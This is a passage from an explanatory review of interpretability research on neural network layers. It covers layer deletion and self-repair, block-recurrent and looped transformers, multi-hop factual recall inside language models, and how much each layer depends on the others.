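These results suggest that layers are more specialised than the average scores indicate, but the positions of the specialised layers vary. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B's performance on a multiple-choice mathematics test was sensitive to deletions in both early and middle layers. It is therefore probably too simple to say that early layers store knowledge and later layers do the reasoning.

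Further training only partly restored the models' arithmetic. When Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of the pruned models on mathematical word problems, Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's score reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning. The researchers do not claim that recovery is impossible. The lost layers may have done work that the shallower networks cannot reproduce, or the retraining may have been too limited.

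It is less clear whether much larger models tolerate deletions equally well, since the largest model in these experiments is Llama 2 70B, from 2023. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model depend little on each other. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) followed up on that work and found that Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters also underuse their depth.

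### Models that read tables

*Is One Layer Enough?* applied the same interventions to six tabular models, transformers that receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows, on 49 classification tasks. As in language models, skipping an early layer did the most harm and skipping a middle or late one did little. But swapping layers generally hurt performance, and the last layer mattered less than it does in language models.

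So a network can work without a layer and still be sensitive to that layer's position. In the two-layer formula, deleting A gives an unfamiliar input to B and the layers after it, while swapping A and B also gives one to A. The paper suggests that recovery may be harder when both layers get unfamiliar inputs. Alternatively, the layers may have learned specialised features that depend on their order.

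The study adapts the four stages of Lad and colleagues to these models. In the first stage, early layers convert the encoded table into a form that the rest of the network can use. Two models that process the table more thoroughly beforehand depended less on their first layer, which supports this interpretation. Next, the layers separate the classes and form labels. Decoders trained separately for each layer already predicted well at this point, much earlier than answers form in language models.

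A third stage, in which the representation becomes readable by the model's own final decoder, was clear in only two of the six models. In the last stage, the model adjusts its confidence. The names and positions of the stages depend partly on the model and its training task, and not every transformer clearly separates building an answer from making it readable.

### How later layers compensate

A network may still work after a layer is deleted because later layers compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose layer 10 normally adds 4 points to the score of the right answer. If an experimenter deletes it and layer 14 then adds 3 points more than usual, the final score falls by only 1. Measuring only the output would therefore understate how much layer 10 normally contributes.

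*Is One Layer Enough?* measured performance after every layer, not just the last, to tell whether a skipped layer was redundant or later layers had repaired the damage. If the layer is redundant, performance should barely change at any depth. If later layers repair the damage, performance should drop at the next layer and then recover. The tabular models recovered this way after deletions in the middle and late layers, most clearly in TabPFN v2, but could not repair the loss of an early layer. TabPFN v2 was also the most sensitive to swaps, so its ability to recover from deletions does not mean that its layers are interchangeable.

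The paper counts self-repair as support for iterative refinement, which does predict it. If each layer halves the remaining error, an error of 8 falls to 4, 2 and 1 over three layers. Without the first layer, the second removes 4 units of error instead of 2, and the network ends with an error of 2. The second layer seems to compensate because it is halving a larger error than usual.

Part of the recovery can come from the final normalisation, without any later layer behaving differently. Suppose the last activations have a length of 4 along the direction of the right answer and 3 in a perpendicular direction, and two layers each contributed half of the 4. Normalising the activations to length 1 gives the right answer a score of 4/5, or 0.8. Deleting one of the two layers halves the length along the right answer's direction, from 4 to 2, but the score after normalisation falls only to 2/√13,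 or about 0.55.

Specialised layers with a backup would produce similar results. In the hypothetical recognising network, the original strokes are still in the stream, so a later layer might also be able to identify the digits from them, but do so only when no digits arrive from layer 4. Deleting layers 1 to 4 would then do little harm, and the network would fail the necessity test even though those layers normally do the recognising. The test of use could still detect their role, because copying a digit from another picture into the stream would change the sum.

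Experimenters can use deletions to look for such hidden roles in two ways. They can hold the later layers' corrections at their values from the unaltered run, which prevents any repair and shows what the deleted layer contributed directly. They can also delete a layer together with its suspected backup and check whether the combined damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects. The second approach requires many more experiments, because a 32-layer model has 32 single layers to delete but 496 pairs, and a backup may be spread over several layers.

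## Rebuilding a network from a few repeated blocks

If several neighbouring layers do the same kind of work, one layer that runs several times should be able to replace them. Researchers have tested this by training copies of existing networks and by building new networks that repeat the same layers. The idea came from the observation that long runs of layers often have very similar activations.

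### Layer similarity matrices

A layer similarity matrix is a square table with one row and one column per layer, in which each entry measures how similar two layers' representations are. Layers can differ in size, and the fifth unit of one layer need not correspond to the fifth unit of another. Researchers therefore often compare them indirectly, with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they calculate how similar its activations are for every pair of images, and subtract the row and column averages. If K and L are the resulting tables for two layers,

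CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨L, L⟩)

where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. CKA is close to 1 if both layers treat the same pairs of images as similar.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used CKA to find layers that contribute little. In an image network made eight times deeper, the later layers closely resembled the last one. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained residual networks of many widths and depths. They found that large networks contained a long run of layers with nearly the same representation. Smaller networks also developed such a run when they had less training data. Deleting some of these layers barely reduced accuracy.

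The same researchers later traced the whole square to a few images with unusually large activations (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, 2022). In one network these images had blue backgrounds, while in another, trained from different starting weights, they had white ones. When they left out the 10% of images with the strongest effect, the square disappeared in all three networks they examined.

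Suppose, for example, that two layers have one unit each, and we compare them on 100 images. One image gives an activation of 100 in both layers, and the other 99 give +1 or −1, with no relation between the layers. CKA is then about 0.98, but it drops close to 0 if we remove that one image.

Layers whose activations are similar for every image may still compute different things, because a small correction leaves the activations looking much the same whatever the correction contains. *Functional Depth Is Learned* reports that in the language model Amber-7B, removing the pair of neighbouring layers with the most similar activations raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair raised it to only 26.9.

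### The Block-Recurrent Hypothesis

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers within each of a range of image transformers, or vision transformers (ViTs). All layers of a transformer write to the same residual stream, so two layers can be compared directly, using the cosine between a token's activations at one and at the other. Every resulting similarity matrix had a few squares of high values along the diagonal, each covering a run of neighbouring layers.

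To find out whether the squares reflect repeated computation, they proposed the Block-Recurrent Hypothesis. Let f_l(x) be the activations after layer l for image x, and let B^(n) mean applying block B n times in a row. The hypothesis is that for every layer l there are a few blocks B_1 to B_k, with k much smaller than l, and repetition counts n_1 to n_k that add up to l, such that

average over images of ‖ f_l(x) − B_k^(n_k)( … B_1^(n_1)(x) … ) ‖ ≤ ε

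A few blocks, each repeated several times, can reproduce the activations of every layer to within an error ε. Suppose the copy of a 12-layer network applies one block seven times and then another five times. Four applications of the first block should match layer 4, and seven of the first followed by two of the second should match layer 9. The copy must also use as much computation as the original. Matching every layer rules out a copy that does nearly all its computation in one block and reproduces only the final output.

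Jacobs and colleagues chose the boundaries between blocks from the similarity matrix. They scored each possible run of layers by averaging all the entries in its square of the matrix, and looked for the division with the highest total score. In a four-layer network, for example, layers 1 and 2 might have a similarity of 0.9, layers 3 and 4 also 0.9, and all other pairs 0.5. Cutting after layer 2 gives two squares that each average 0.95, for a total of 1.90. Cutting after layer 1 gives 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, so the first division scores higher. For deeper networks, an algorithm builds the best division of all the layers from the best divisions of shorter runs.

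### Training a copy of DINOv2

The main test used the 12-layer base version of DINOv2, an image transformer that provides general-purpose features for many vision systems. With two blocks, the algorithm placed the boundary after layer 7. With three blocks, it grouped layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

Jacobs and colleagues first trained each block separately. At the start, a block received DINOv2's activations at one layer and had to predict those at the next. Training this way is easy, but the block never learns to handle its own errors, which can build up when it runs repeatedly. An error that grew by half at each layer would be 86 times as large after 11 layers. A three-block copy trained only in this way classified 3.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Gradually making each block continue from its own output raised this to 72.7%. The other large improvement came next, when the researchers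 connected the blocks and trained them together to match all 12 layers.

They compared the finished copies with DINOv2 by training simple readouts on the final activations for three tasks: classifying photographs, labelling each pixel by what it shows (segmentation), and estimating how far away each point is. Higher scores are better for the first two tasks, and lower errors for the third.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Distance error |
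|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with two blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Copy with three blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Copy with four blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, base version (the original) | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Copies with two blocks recover 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and copies with three recover 98%. They do less well on the other two tasks, where even copies with four blocks score below the small version of DINOv2. Repeated blocks seem to preserve what an image shows better than they preserve local detail.

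The copies also match DINOv2's individual layers less closely than one would expect from the accuracy. The cosine similarity between their activations and DINOv2's was mostly above 0.7. Chance would give a value near zero, but at 0.7 only about half of the activations' squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the original direction. The hypothesis doesn't specify how small ε must be, so whether DINOv2 satisfies it depends on how much error one accepts.

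The repetitions also differ slightly, because each block receives the number of the layer it is imitating and uses it to rescale its outputs. In the three-block copy, adding the layer number raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% before the blocks were connected.

### Replacing layers and dropping them in training

Jacobs and colleagues also tested the block boundaries in DINOv2 itself by replacing one, two or three layers with other layers of the same network. The network stayed accurate when the replacements came from the same block, but accuracy collapsed when they came from a different one. This version of the order test suggests that layers are interchangeable within a block but not between blocks. Distance may explain part of the difference, since layers in the same block are usually closer together. Comparing pairs at equal distances, such as layers 6 and 7 with layers 7 and 8, would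 show whether the boundary itself matters.

A smaller experiment, on a transformer trained to classify CIFAR-100 photographs, compared the chosen boundaries with random ones. Copies with the chosen boundaries often scored more than one standard deviation above copies with random boundaries.

The way a network is trained also affects how well repeated blocks can copy it. Stochastic depth, a common training technique, skips each layer with a fixed probability at every training step. Jacobs and colleagues trained image transformers with different probabilities and found that more skipping made the layers more similar and the copies more accurate. This is probably because each layer has to work with or without its neighbours, which favours layers that take input in the same format and do similar jobs. Some of the repetition may come from this technique rather than from the task of recognising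 images.

Untrained networks were even easier to copy than trained ones, so ease of copying alone is not evidence that a network has learned to repeat itself. The replacement test is more informative because it shows which trained layers can substitute for each other.

### Repetition within stages

The results suggest a way to reconcile the pipeline and refinement readings. DINOv2 may have a few stages that do different work, while the layers within each stage repeat roughly the same operation. A digit-sum network, for example, might repeat one block to recognise the digits and another to add them. Greff and colleagues had proposed much the same arrangement for residual networks.

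Jacobs and colleagues found further signs of refinement in a larger version of DINOv2. When they slightly disturbed the activations at one layer, later layers moved them back towards their original course. The speed at which activations change direction also shifted abruptly at the block boundaries. This is weaker evidence for separate stages, because a sudden change of direction lowers the similarity between layers, which the algorithm uses to place the boundaries.

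Jacobs and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. It shows that a program with a few repeated blocks can approximate DINOv2, but not that DINOv2 runs such a program. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition gives the same answers as one that looks them up in a table. Matching every layer weakens this objection, since the copy must produce similar intermediate results, but the steps between them could still differ. A block of this size also has roughly seven million weights, so it could learn to recognise which layer it is replacing and do that layer's particular job, especially as it receives the layer's number.

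A stricter test would be to disturb the copy and the original in the same way, for instance by patching in activations from another image, and check whether both respond similarly at every later layer.

### One block for every layer

The question of what the original does disappears if a network has repeated layers from the start. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained image transformers that apply a single block 12 or 24 times. They compared these with ordinary transformers of the same width and depth, trained in the same way:

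| Width | Steps | Ordinary transformer | Single-block transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% (22.0 million weights) | 68.1% (2.5 million) |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% (86.6 million weights) | 77.9% (8.6 million) |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% (304.3 million weights) | 80.5% (14.6 million) |

If the network is wide enough, one repeated block performs nearly as well as 24 different ones. Distinct blocks matter much more in the narrow network. With 12 steps in total, its accuracy rose from 68.1% with one block to 72.9% with two, 75.4% with three, 76.4% with four and 78.1% with six. Using each of six blocks twice was therefore almost as accurate as using twelve distinct blocks, which reached 78.2%.

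The single-block network still seems to go through stages. Byra and colleagues found that its attention fell on the main object most often around the middle steps, and less often after that. When they stopped the network early and applied its final classifier, accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. Some of that delay may arise because the classifier was trained only on the last step's output and doesn't work on the formats of earlier steps. But the images that most strongly activated particular units also changed, from simple textures at early steps to more structured patterns later, even though the units' weights stayed the same.

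Byra and colleagues split the repeated block's weight matrices into separate directions and estimated which directions mattered most at each step. They then removed 60% of the directions in one of the attention matrices. The network still classified about 54% of images correctly when they chose which directions to keep separately for each step, but only about 23% when they kept the same directions at every step. Accuracy also fell when they used each step's chosen directions at the wrong step, so the network relies on different parts of the same block at different steps.

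A block with fixed weights can do different jobs because its input changes. Suppose one rule in a block writes the digits if the stream contains strokes but no digits, and another writes the sum if it contains digits but no sum. The first application of the block recognises the digits and the second adds them. These sub-tasks must happen in that order, but swapping the two applications changes nothing because they are the same block, so the order test would miss the two sub-tasks. Layers in ordinary networks that can replace each other may also share the same set of rules without doing the same job on a given input. The number of blocks in a copy of DINOv2 is therefore not a count of its sub-tasks.

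Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, showed directly that one block can perform different operations. They trained small transformers to follow eight-step paths through a graph by applying a two-layer block six or eight times, and rewarded only the final answer. Some paths advanced mainly one node each time the block was applied, and others mainly two.

They then froze one of these networks and trained linear maps to adjust the activations before one extra application of the block. One map made the block advance one node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance two nodes in 98.2%. Each map treats every token separately, so only the block can follow the graph's connections. The maps were trained to produce these results, so they show what the block can do more than what it usually does. Control also weakened with repetition, and accuracy fell to 56.3%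 after three applications of the one-node map.

### Looped language models

Looped language models repeat a group of different layers instead of a single block. Some also have a few layers that run only once, before or after the loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether four looped models spread one set of stages over all the loops or repeat the stages in every loop.

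They looked for three kinds of behaviour, adapted from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' account of mixing, compression and refinement. To measure mixing, they calculated how widely each token spreads its attention. They used linear probes to test how well each layer represents the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the logit lens to follow the model's prediction.

Most of the models repeated the stages in every loop, in roughly the order found in ordinary language models. Ouro, which loops all its layers, had a mixing pattern similar to Llama's in each loop. Near the start of Ouro's later loops, the logit lens became less accurate and then recovered, as if the model first converted its prediction back into a form that the early layers could use. Parcae, another looped model, resembled a version of itself trained with only one pass.

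A Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one repeated only the middle stages, while the layers outside the loop handled the beginning and the end. Its stages are weaker evidence because it inherited them from the original Llama, whereas Ouro and Parcae learned theirs while training with loops. Huginn, which repeats a core of four layers, was the exception and did not match any ordinary model the researchers knew of.

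Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a similar contrast in a larger Ouro model, with 48 layers looped four times. They gave it a sentence about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The concept of Italy was present in the middle layers of both the second and third loops, but a linear map from one to the other failed to carry it across. Ouro is trained to produce a readable prediction at the end of every loop, so each loop seems to convert its results into that form and the next seems to rebuild the concept. Wang and Reid had to intervene in every remaining loop to change or remove a concept.

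Huginn, by contrast, kept such content available throughout its 16 repetitions. Further interventions showed that it does this by continually recomputing the content from the original input, which it receives again at each repetition.

Whether the stages stay the same over many loops depends on whether the activations settle. In three of the four models that Blayney and colleagues studied, each layer's activations soon became nearly constant from one loop to the next, although different layers settled at different values. In the fourth model, Ouro, the activations kept drifting, and the stages drifted too when the model ran for more loops than in training.

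To test this link, they trained small versions of Parcae that differed in a number ρ, the share of the activations that carries over to the next loop. Leaving out the non-linear part of the network, the update is

x(t+1) = ρ · x(t) + input

With a constant input of 1, x approaches 1.33 if ρ is 0.25, but grows by 1 each loop if ρ is 1. The researchers trained the models with at most 16 loops and then ran them for up to 128. With ρ at 0.25, the pattern of mixing stayed close to the one at 16 loops and the predictions remained good, but with ρ at 1, the pattern drifted and the predictions got worse.

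## Whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones

Layers that do different jobs form a pipeline only if later layers use the results of earlier ones. Deleting or repeating layers tests this only indirectly, so some researchers have followed particular intermediate results through language models, while others have measured how much each layer's correction depends on the layers before it. The two kinds of study seem to disagree about how much later layers in language models build on earlier results.

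### Joining word pieces into words

Assembling words is the clearest candidate for an early sub-task. Language models have single tokens for common words but break rarer ones into pieces, so "unhappiness" may be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where these pieces become one word, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B.

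One experiment compared real words with nonwords made by shuffling the pieces of real words. A simple classifier that read the activations at the last piece could barely tell the two apart in the first layers, but was right 89% of the time at layer 13. When it read the activations at the second-to-last piece, it reached only 61%, so it was probably detecting complete words and not just familiar combinations of pieces.

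They also took words that are normally a single token and split them into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the activations at the last piece with the model's input vectors for all tokens. At layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced typos instead, the closest match was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

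Words that always take several tokens have no input vector of their own. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model put it into words. The second prompt asked the model to repeat a word, and the activation replaced that word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. The model could not reproduce about 23% of the words from any layer's activations.

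Assembling a word from its pieces seems to take two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the pieces before it, then this attention drops by up to 90%. Feed-forward blocks then add a representation of the whole word. When the researchers removed the feed-forward corrections that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, recovery of artificially split words fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random corrections had little effect. This test is partly circular, because the researchers used the same readout to select the corrections and score the result.

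A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered correctly 88% of the time. Removing random feed-forward corrections lowered this to 74%, and removing the ones that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. Recalling the capital therefore depends on the assembled name. Word assembly passes the tests of presence, necessity and use. Kaplan and colleagues did not test order, but swapping the first layer had a severe effect in Lad and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that assembly cannot happen in just any layer.

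### Recalling a fact

A model that has assembled a name can look up facts about it. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for where this happens. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, then again with noise added to the subject so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run. Restoring a middle-layer activation at the last token of the subject often brought the answer back, and most of this effect came from feed-forward blocks.

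Mor Geva, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the steps around that site. For "Beats Music is owned by", they are roughly as follows:

1. Early feed-forward blocks enrich the last token of "Beats Music" with many associated facts. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so this enrichment cannot depend on the words "is owned by".
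2. Attention passes the relation, ownership, to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention extracts the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject and brings it to the last token.

To establish the order, the researchers blocked the last token from attending to parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. The layers where blocking the relation did the most harm came before those where blocking the subject did. The blocking is also evidence that the third step uses the first step's output, because the third step fails without access to it.

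Meng and colleagues went on to change facts by editing the weights of a middle feed-forward block, in the region where the tracing effect was strongest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. A plausible explanation is that if an edit makes any layer write a new attribute into the residual stream at the subject's last token, the attribute stays there until attention extracts it, wherever the original fact came from. Successfully changing an answer by editing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer normally supplies that answer.

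### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first identify Texas and then recall its capital, Austin. This is a two-hop question, and Texas is the bridge entity. But the model could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the feed-forward blocks with a more interpretable approximation and maps which features contribute to which others on a single prompt. The map showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This satisfies the use test, since later layers took a different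 state and returned its capital. The map also included a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined both methods.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the same sequence in many questions and six models with 32 to 80 layers. One question was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose bridge entity is John Lennon. To remove many shortcuts, they left out questions that a model could still answer with the song or the first relation missing. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, Patchscopes could first recover Lennon from the last token of the song's title at layer 8 on average, and Yoko Ono from the last token of the prompt at layer 17. Between those layers, attention carried information from the first position to the second.

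Models often failed such questions even though they knew both facts. Biran and colleagues suspected that the first hop sometimes finishes too late, after the layers that could supply the second fact. They tested this by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same token, which gives the model another chance to use the earlier layers. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. Even the smallest models have hundreds of such pairs, so always using the same pair would fix fewer questions. The timing evidence is also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared in later layers for failed questions than for successful ones in four of the models, but in slightly earlier layers in the other two.

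Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on single invented facts and on some of the two-hop questions that combine them. The network learned to answer new questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, but consistently failed if it had been trained on that fact only on its own.

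In both cases the lower layers produced the bridge entity correctly by layer 5. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activation for this entity with one for the same entity from a different context. Late in training, the network still gave the right answer, so the upper layers use the bridge entity when they can. But when a fact appears alone, the lower layers find its answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to apply that fact to an entity the lower layers have just identified. Using the same weights for the lower four and upper four layers largely solved the problem, because whatever the lower layers learn is then available to the upper ones.

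Looping may help less under more realistic training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models to predict every token, as language models do, instead of only the answers. Both a standard and a looped transformer failed almost all questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. A loop that passed on the bridge entity as an ordinary token vector worked almost perfectly in two of three variants when trained only on answers, but when it was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then fell.

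How a large model learned a fact also affects whether it can combine that fact with another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. Natural facts have probably appeared in many contexts during training, including as the second step of a longer inference.

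With more hops, the order of the steps becomes less clear. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops that models answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject around layer 6. A strict pipeline could not produce this order. They propose that shallow layers recall many related entities at once and deeper attention layers select among them. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou describe a more sequential process. In their account, enrichment and extraction each happen twice, first for the entity and then for the relation, and multi-hop failures often arise in the last of these four stages.

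### How much each layer depends on the others

Tracing follows one intermediate result at a time. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) instead measured the dependence between every pair of layers, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model on a prompt, ran it again without layer s, and compared the corrections that each later layer l made in the two runs:

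effect of s on l = ‖f_l(h(l)) − f_l(h̃(l))‖ / ‖f_l(h(l))‖

where h̃(l) is the input to layer l when layer s is missing. If layer 30 normally adds a correction of length 10, and skipping layer 12 changes that correction by a vector of length 4, the effect is 0.4. The researchers used ten school-level mathematics problems and took the largest effect over all tokens and problems, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still count.

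Several measurements changed around the middle of the network. Corrections became much smaller relative to the residual stream, except in the last few layers. They had tended to cancel what was already in the stream in much of the first half, but strengthened it in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the corrections of later layers, but changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an early layer. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the final prediction there. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important work, but mostly independently of each other.

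They then skipped each layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Late layers therefore do not seem to produce intermediate results that the model reuses at later tokens. The architecture partly explains this, because what layer 70 writes at one token can reach later tokens only through the attention of layers 71 to 80. But that limit tightens gradually with depth, so it would not by itself cause a sudden drop at the middle.

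If a model solves a problem step by step within its layers, problems with more steps should involve deeper layers. To test this, the researchers calculated a depth score:

depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is the average effect of layer l on later layers at future tokens. The score stayed about the same for competition mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and for factual questions with increasing numbers of hops, with 20 examples at each level. In an arithmetic example, they also replaced the activations of one token at a time with an uninformative average. All the numbers in the calculation mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after it. In a step-by-step calculation, the numbers for the later steps should have mattered for longer.

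Finally, they asked whether deeper models compute anything that shallower ones don't. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with a separate map for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 7 of the small model would correspond to about layer 12 of the large one. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers, as Parley's twelve-layer transformer did. But these maps could miss a new sub-result that takes up only a small part of the activations, and the researchers tested only one pair of models.

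The pattern may extend beyond text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein models and found that a subset of layers often does most of the useful computation, while the rest mainly refine it. One language model, Qwen 3 32B, was different. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and it combined information from earlier tokens only from about layer 40 onward. After that point, all the earlier computations seemed to matter.

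### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

Much of the conflict disappears if the model finishes combining facts by the middle of the network. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues could recover the bridge entity at layer 27 on average and the answer at layer 31. Both steps come before the change that Csordás and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3.1 70B. A model can therefore combine two facts in its first half and use its second half mainly to refine the prediction.

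One possible reason additional hops do not increase the depth score is that the score is too coarse. Suppose that in a 32-layer network the first 16 layers have an effect of 1 each and the others 0.1, which gives a depth score of 9.95. If an extra hop raises the effect of layer 20 from 0.1 to 0.5, the score rises only to 10.18. Twenty examples might not be enough to detect such a change. Taking the largest effect over many tokens can also hide differences, because a single token that depends heavily on a layer sets that layer's value for both easy and hard problems.

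A single trace, such as the Dallas example, can show that a model uses an intermediate result, but not how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe in detail are successes.

Gupta and colleagues found that easy tokens settle earlier than hard ones, which can be consistent with a fixed depth of computation. A token settles when the lens's top guess stops changing, but later layers can keep adjusting the probability of that guess. The depth score also describes whole answers, which contain both easy and hard tokens.

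### Newer tests of harder questions

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* supports Csordás and colleagues. Qwen 2.5 models used about the same share of their layers on common-sense questions, school mathematics and competition problems. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their layers either, so their better results probably come from the longer text. But estimates of how many layers a model uses depend heavily on the measure. For one 28-layer model on the common-sense questions, the last layer that does substantial new work was 17, 25 or 26, depending on which of three measures was used. For another model on school mathematics, it was 1, 16 or 23. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

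Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that averaging over many answer tokens can hide differences. They tested models on family stories that require combining 2 to 10 relations to reach a one-word answer, such as "grandson". In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens began to show the right answer several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

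Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and traced the effects with patching. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally spread to other tokens at earlier layers, so the models used more layers to mix information between tokens. The researchers call the evidence from ordinary pretrained models limited. The number of relations in a story may also overstate its difficulty. Before the change, the stories in the main patching test contained only brothers and sisters. Adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer the same, so a model could solve such a story by finding the one relation that matters.

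The pattern became clearer when the researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. The right answer then emerged at later layers for longer stories, especially in larger models, but the models lost their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, especially if they did not also have to predict the text of the questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, however, had only a marginal effect. Models may therefore use a fixed depth partly because they are trained on general text, which requires the late layers to match the probabilities of many unpredictable words.

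Models of moderate size may also be poorly suited to studying composition. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models on a very simple two-hop question. The prompt gives Ann's year of birth, states that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and asks for Bob's year of birth. With three possible years, guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, and they lost most of this advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 unrelated tokens.

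Larger models are better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) asked models two-hop questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon), as well as longer ones, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4, though there is a small chance that Gemini did some hidden reasoning before answering. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

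Another model, Claude Opus 4, scored 17% on two-hop questions, and 31% when each question was followed by meaningless tokens (a count from 1 to 300). The extra tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't add layers, so the longest possible chain of steps stays the same. Many of the failures without the extra tokens must therefore have had a cause other than too few layers.

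## Whether sub-tasks have separate modules

A digit-sum network has to recognise two digits before it can add them, but it can recognise both at once. One group of units could identify the left digit while another group, in the same layers, identifies the right one. Both sub-tasks would then span the same several layers, so none of those layers would have a single function. Deleting one of the layers would damage both sub-tasks, while deleting one group of units would damage only one. A group like this is a module if it serves one function and the rest of the network can work without it.

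### Clusters of strongly connected units

Researchers can look for modules without considering what the network computes, by examining only its weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which each unit is a point and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm divided the units into 12 groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. The score for a division is

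n-cut = Σ (strength of connections leaving a group) / (total strength of the connections of its units)

If a group's units have connections with a total strength of 10, and connections with a combined strength of 2 lead to other groups, the group adds 0.2 to the score. Untrained networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so in an average group about 86% of the connection strength led to other groups.

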